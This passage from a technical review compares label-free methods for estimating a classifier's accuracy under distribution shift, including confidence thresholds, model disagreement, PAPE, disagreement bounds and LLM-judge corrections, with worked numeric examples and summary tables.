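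All the methods did badly on new subpopulations. Nonliving-26 groups ImageNet's classes into broader categories, and in its hardest version, the source and target contain different kinds of object within each category. The covariate shift assumption cannot determine accuracy on the target inputs, since none of them occur in the source data. The networks remained far too confident about the unfamiliar objects, and the threshold corrected only part of this overconfidence.

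Fitting a line did not solve this problem either. On Living-17, a similar dataset, Garg and colleagues fitted difference of confidences to labelled targets with familiar subpopulations, then applied the fit to targets with new subpopulations. This reduced the method's error from 24.4 to 13.3 points, but thresholded confidence, which used no labelled targets, had an error of 10.2 points.

### When the threshold is exact

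Garg and colleagues also describe a simple model in which the threshold method estimates accuracy correctly. Each case has a feature x, which determines the label, and a feature s, a misleading clue that usually matches the label in the source data. As an invented example, suppose x is spread evenly from 1 to 11 in one class and from −11 to −1 in the other, and s is 1 or −1. The classifier predicts the first class if x + 3s is positive, and its confidence rises with the distance of x + 3s from zero.

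When s matches the label, this distance is at least 4 and the prediction is right. When s does not match, the prediction is wrong if x is within 3 of zero, which is true of 20% of the mismatched cases. The source threshold is a distance of 1. Mismatched cases fall below it when the absolute value of x is between 2 and 4, which is also true of 20% of them. Half of the cases below the threshold are errors, and the other half are correct predictions that offset an equal number of errors above the threshold.

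If the share of mismatched cases rises from 10% to 50%, the true error rate and the share of cases below the threshold both rise from 2% to 10%. The estimate stays exact however common the mismatches become, because the distribution of x within each group doesn't change. Average confidence estimates accuracy incorrectly on the same data because the classifier's scores are poorly calibrated.

The estimate can become biased if the range of x within each class changes. If the size of x now ranges only from 1 to 3.5, 80% of mismatched cases are errors but only 60% fall below the threshold. If half of all cases are mismatched, true accuracy is 60% but the estimate is 70%. Garg and colleagues say that narrowing the range leads to an overestimate, but in this example that happens only when the upper limit is below 4.

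Every target distribution in this example satisfies covariate shift, because x determines the label and all target inputs can occur in the source distribution. Correct importance weights would therefore give the right accuracy even where the threshold method fails. But Garg and colleagues found that their version of importance weighting was sensitive to how they binned the scores.

### Disagreement and accuracy on the line

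Jiang and colleagues (2021) proposed training two models on the same data with different random seeds and estimating the error rate on the target from how often they disagree there. Suppose 90% of the models trained this way would call a certain kind of patient ill, and 90% of such patients are ill. A randomly chosen model is wrong about such a patient with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%, which is also the probability that two independently trained models disagree.

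This equality requires the models' votes to be calibrated on the target. If 90% of the models still vote "ill" but only half of such patients are ill, the error rate rises to 50% while disagreement stays at 18%. Mistakes that the models share also produce no disagreement. This may explain the error of 17.9 points on Amazon reviews, where the models started from the same pretrained network.

A related approach uses many models and assumes that their target accuracies lie on a straight line when plotted against their source accuracies, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. An operator who knows the line can read off a new model's target accuracy from its source accuracy, but finding the line normally requires target labels. Baek and colleagues (2022) avoid this requirement by assuming that the rate at which pairs of models agree follows the same line as accuracy. The operator can measure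 agreement in both populations without target labels and use it to find the line.

Suppose one pair of models agrees on 90% of source cases and 80% of target cases, and another pair on 94% and 86%. The line through these points has a slope of 1.5, so a model with a source accuracy of 92% would have an estimated target accuracy of 83%. (In practice, the method first transforms the percentages to make the line straighter.)

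Label shift can break this pattern. A classifier with a sensitivity of 35% and a specificity of 95% would have the same source accuracy as the clinic's classifier in the running example. When the prevalence rises to 40%, the clinic's classifier is 86% accurate and the other is 71% accurate. A line gives only one target accuracy for each source accuracy, so it cannot fit both classifiers.

### An estimator built for covariate shift

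Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, start from covariate shift and recalibrate the scores for each new target. Their method, PAPE, has three steps:

1. Train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, and use it to estimate the importance weight of each source case.
2. Fit a function c that converts the deployed model's score into the probability of a positive label, giving each labelled source case its weight.
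3. Apply c to the target scores and average the probability that each prediction is right.

The weights matter when the score leaves out information about the label. In the earlier example with clear and borderline flags, accuracy is 83.2% under covariate shift if all the additional flags in the target are clear cases. An operator who calibrates the flag on unweighted source data still estimates 78.4%. Weighting raises the estimated risk for flagged people from 47% to about 60%, and PAPE then gives 83.2%. If label shift holds instead, recalibration that assumes covariate shift cannot in general give the correct accuracy.

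Białek and colleagues prove that the estimate is off by at most the average calibration error of c on the target. The same method can also estimate measures such as F1, though the proof doesn't cover it. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of positive cases flagged.

They compared estimators on American census data, with 959 combinations of dataset and model. The models were trained on data from 2015, the estimators used labels from 2016, and the targets were batches of 2,000 people from 2017 and 2018. The table gives the average error in units of the standard error of a batch, which is about 0.9 percentage points when accuracy is 80%:

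| Estimator | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No change since 2016 | 1.62 | 2.53 |
| Confidence optimal transport | 2.10 | not estimated |
| Thresholded confidence | 1.58 | 2.97 |
| Difference of confidences | 1.13 | 2.56 |
| Average confidence, recalibrated on source data | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| Importance weighting | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| PAPE | 0.97 | 0.90 |

Even a perfect estimate of the expected accuracy would have an error of about 0.8, because chance affects the measured accuracy of each batch. PAPE therefore removes about four-fifths of the avoidable error in accuracy, which suggests that changes in the posterior were small over these two years. Its lead over importance weighting is statistically significant but is less than a tenth of a percentage point at 80% accuracy, though it was larger when accuracy had changed a lot. Most of the researchers work at NannyML, which sells monitoring software.

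Confidence optimal transport did worse than assuming no change. It pairs the target scores with labels in their source proportions and uses the average distance between them as its estimate of the error rate. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) points out that this assumes the class proportions have hardly changed. In the running example, that assumption fails under both covariate shift and label shift.

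Białek and colleagues acknowledge that PAPE fails under concept shift and on inputs missing from the source, and that it needs more data as the number of features grows. In 2023, *Distance Matters for Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* proposed a check for images far from the training data, where the classifier's confidence may be badly calibrated. Flagging these images prevents the estimator from relying on that confidence, but the operator still needs labels to learn how accurate the classifier is on them.

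### Bounds from disagreement

An operator who has to decide whether to keep using a classifier may prefer a lower limit on its accuracy to a single estimate. Rosenfeld and Garg proposed such a limit in 2023, based on what they call disagreement discrepancy. If a fixed rule determines the true label of every input, a classifier's error rate is its rate of disagreement with that rule, so

target error = source error + (disagreement with the truth on the target − disagreement with the truth on the source)

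The difference between the classifier's target error and its source error is unknown. The method therefore trains a second model, the critic, to agree with the deployed classifier on the source and disagree with it on the target as much as possible. The bound assumes that the critic's disagreement with the classifier increases from source to target by at least as much as the classifier's error does. If so, adding that increase in disagreement to the source error gives an upper limit on the target error.

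When the flag is the only input, the best critic is the rule that labels everyone healthy. Its disagreement with the classifier rises by 21 points, the same as the flag rate. The error rate is therefore at most 11% + 21% = 32%, so accuracy is at least 68%. This holds under both label shift and covariate shift, and is far tighter than the minimum accuracy of 22% from Ben-David and colleagues' bound.

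Under covariate shift, the bound always holds if the critic can be any function of the inputs. Each input contributes its error probability times q(x) − p(x) to the change in error. The sum can't exceed the total of the positive differences, which the best critic achieves. But a trained network may fall short of that maximum, and other shifts can break the bound. In the pure concept shift described earlier, the flag rate stays at 17%, so the bound stays at 89% while accuracy falls to 82.7%.

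*ODD* (2025) refines the bound to account for the overlap between source and target. In its comparison on image benchmarks, average confidence and confidence optimal transport both usually overestimated accuracy, which shows why a bound may be useful. Average confidence was off by about 11 points on average and was too high in more than 90% of cases. Confidence optimal transport was off by 7 to 8 points and was too high in about 75% to 82% of cases.

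### Language-model classifiers

The 2022 experiments included DistilBERT, a small language model trained to classify text. When it had to recognise toxic comments in the Civil Comments dataset, the accuracy estimate from thresholded confidence was off by about 7 points and the estimate from average confidence by 11.

Later models often express high confidence whether they are right or wrong. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) asked Qwen2.5-72B, an open language model, whether one variable directly causes another. Its stated confidence and output probabilities both clustered near the top of the scale, for both right and wrong answers. Average confidence would then be high at almost any accuracy, and a threshold would have few distinct scores to separate. Agreement between answers to different prompts, or between models, better indicated which answers were right.

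*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) also uses agreement, to calibrate confidence without labels. When the language of the questions changed, the method's average calibration error was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the model's output probabilities. Average confidence differs from accuracy by at most the calibration error, so the average gap was at most 8 points for the method and 14 for the output probabilities. A variant of the method did worse than the output probabilities on a new set of math problems, which suggests that the relationship between probability and agreement also changes between datasets.

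Another approach uses a second language model to judge whether each answer is right. Suppose labelled examples show that the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If it accepts 55% of the target answers, the estimated accuracy is (0.55 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 50%. This is the two-class confusion-matrix method, with "right" and "wrong" as the classes. It assumes label shift, which here means that the judge's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers are the same on the target data as on the labelled examples.

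*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) tested this correction in simulations where the true accuracy was 50% on the target and between 25% and 75% on the labelled examples. The correction stayed unbiased because the simulations kept the judge's error rates fixed. Most of the other estimators rely on assumptions that fail when accuracy differs between the labelled examples and the target.

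None of these three newer studies compares average confidence, difference of confidences and thresholded confidence as estimates of a language-model classifier's accuracy.

### Benchmark results and shift models

Garg and colleagues' main evidence for the threshold method is that one threshold works well on many different targets. One could argue that operators therefore don't need to choose a shift model. Real shifts are not arbitrary, and if confidence and accuracy fall together with many new cameras and data sources, they will probably do so with the next one. A method with a good record may then be more useful than one whose proof depends on an assumption nobody can check.

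But a method's good record is evidence only about similar shifts. Of the 99 targets based on the full ImageNet collection, 95 use synthetic corruptions (19 kinds, each at five strengths). Adding noise or blur to a photograph does not change its correct label or the class proportions, so these 95 targets cannot test how a method handles a change in prevalence or in how annotators label images.

The ranking of methods also changes with the data. Thresholded confidence was far better than difference of confidences on ImageNet, but on the census data it was worse than difference of confidences and hardly better than assuming no change. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on 197 shifts in three image tasks, using models trained on data in which some classes were rare. The average error was 4.4 points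 for thresholded confidence, 7.3 for average confidence after temperature scaling and 10.4 for difference of confidences.

Calibrating the confidence separately for each predicted class reduced these errors to 3.5, 7.1 and 9.8 points. Combining temperature scaling with class-specific thresholds gave the lowest error, 2.9 points. But when the target contained only the two rarest classes, the average error across methods was 27.0 points with ordinary calibration and 21.7 with class-specific calibration.

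Class-specific calibration, which Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues describe as robust to label shift, assumes that accuracy stays the same among cases with the same predicted class and confidence. Label shift changes this accuracy. In the running example, the share of correct flags rises from 47% to 84%, but the method would still give an accuracy estimate of 78.4%.

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that most research on accuracy estimation makes strong assumptions about the source of a change. It considers changes in the population and in data quality together. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) tests estimators separately on sparse covariate shifts, sparse joint shifts and natural shifts. This helps show which assumptions a method needs. An operator can run a similar test on past batches whose labels have since arrived. Good results would support using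 the estimator as long as new shifts resemble the old ones.

### The estimators compared

| Method | Implied assumption | Best evidence | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | Confidence is calibrated on the target; with source posteriors, covariate shift is enough | Beat more complex estimators in many simulated covariate shifts (Kivimäki and colleagues) | Label shift; overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs |
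| Difference of confidences | Average overconfidence is the same in source and target | Close to the best methods for accuracy on census data (Białek and colleagues) | Off by 29 points on new subpopulations |
| Thresholded confidence | Correct predictions below the threshold and errors above it stay equally common | Off by 0.8 points on natural ImageNet shifts (Garg and colleagues) | Off by 18 points on new subpopulations; hardly better than assuming no change on census data |
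| Class-specific calibration | Accuracy is unchanged among cases with the same predicted class and confidence | Off by 2.9 points over 197 image shifts, with class-specific thresholds (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues) | Off by about 22 points when only the rarest classes remain |
| Disagreement of two models | The models' votes are calibrated on the target | Off by 4.8 points on newly collected CIFAR-10 photographs (Garg and colleagues) | Mistakes that the models share; off by 18 points on Amazon reviews |
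| Agreement on the line | Accuracy and agreement follow the same line | Not tested in the comparisons above | Label shift, when models differ in sensitivity and specificity |
| Confidence optimal transport | Class proportions are unchanged | Off by 7 to 8 points on image benchmarks, against 11 for average confidence (*ODD*) | Worse than assuming no change on census data |
| PAPE | Covariate shift, with all target inputs possible at the source | Lowest error on census data (Białek and colleagues) | Concept shift; unseen inputs; many features with little data |
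| Disagreement-discrepancy bound | The critic's disagreement grows at least as much as the classifier's error | Always valid under covariate shift if the critic can be any function | Pure concept shift |
| Judge corrected for its errors | The judge's error rates on right and wrong answers are unchanged | Unbiased in simulations with fixed error rates (*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*) | A judge that becomes stricter or more lenient |
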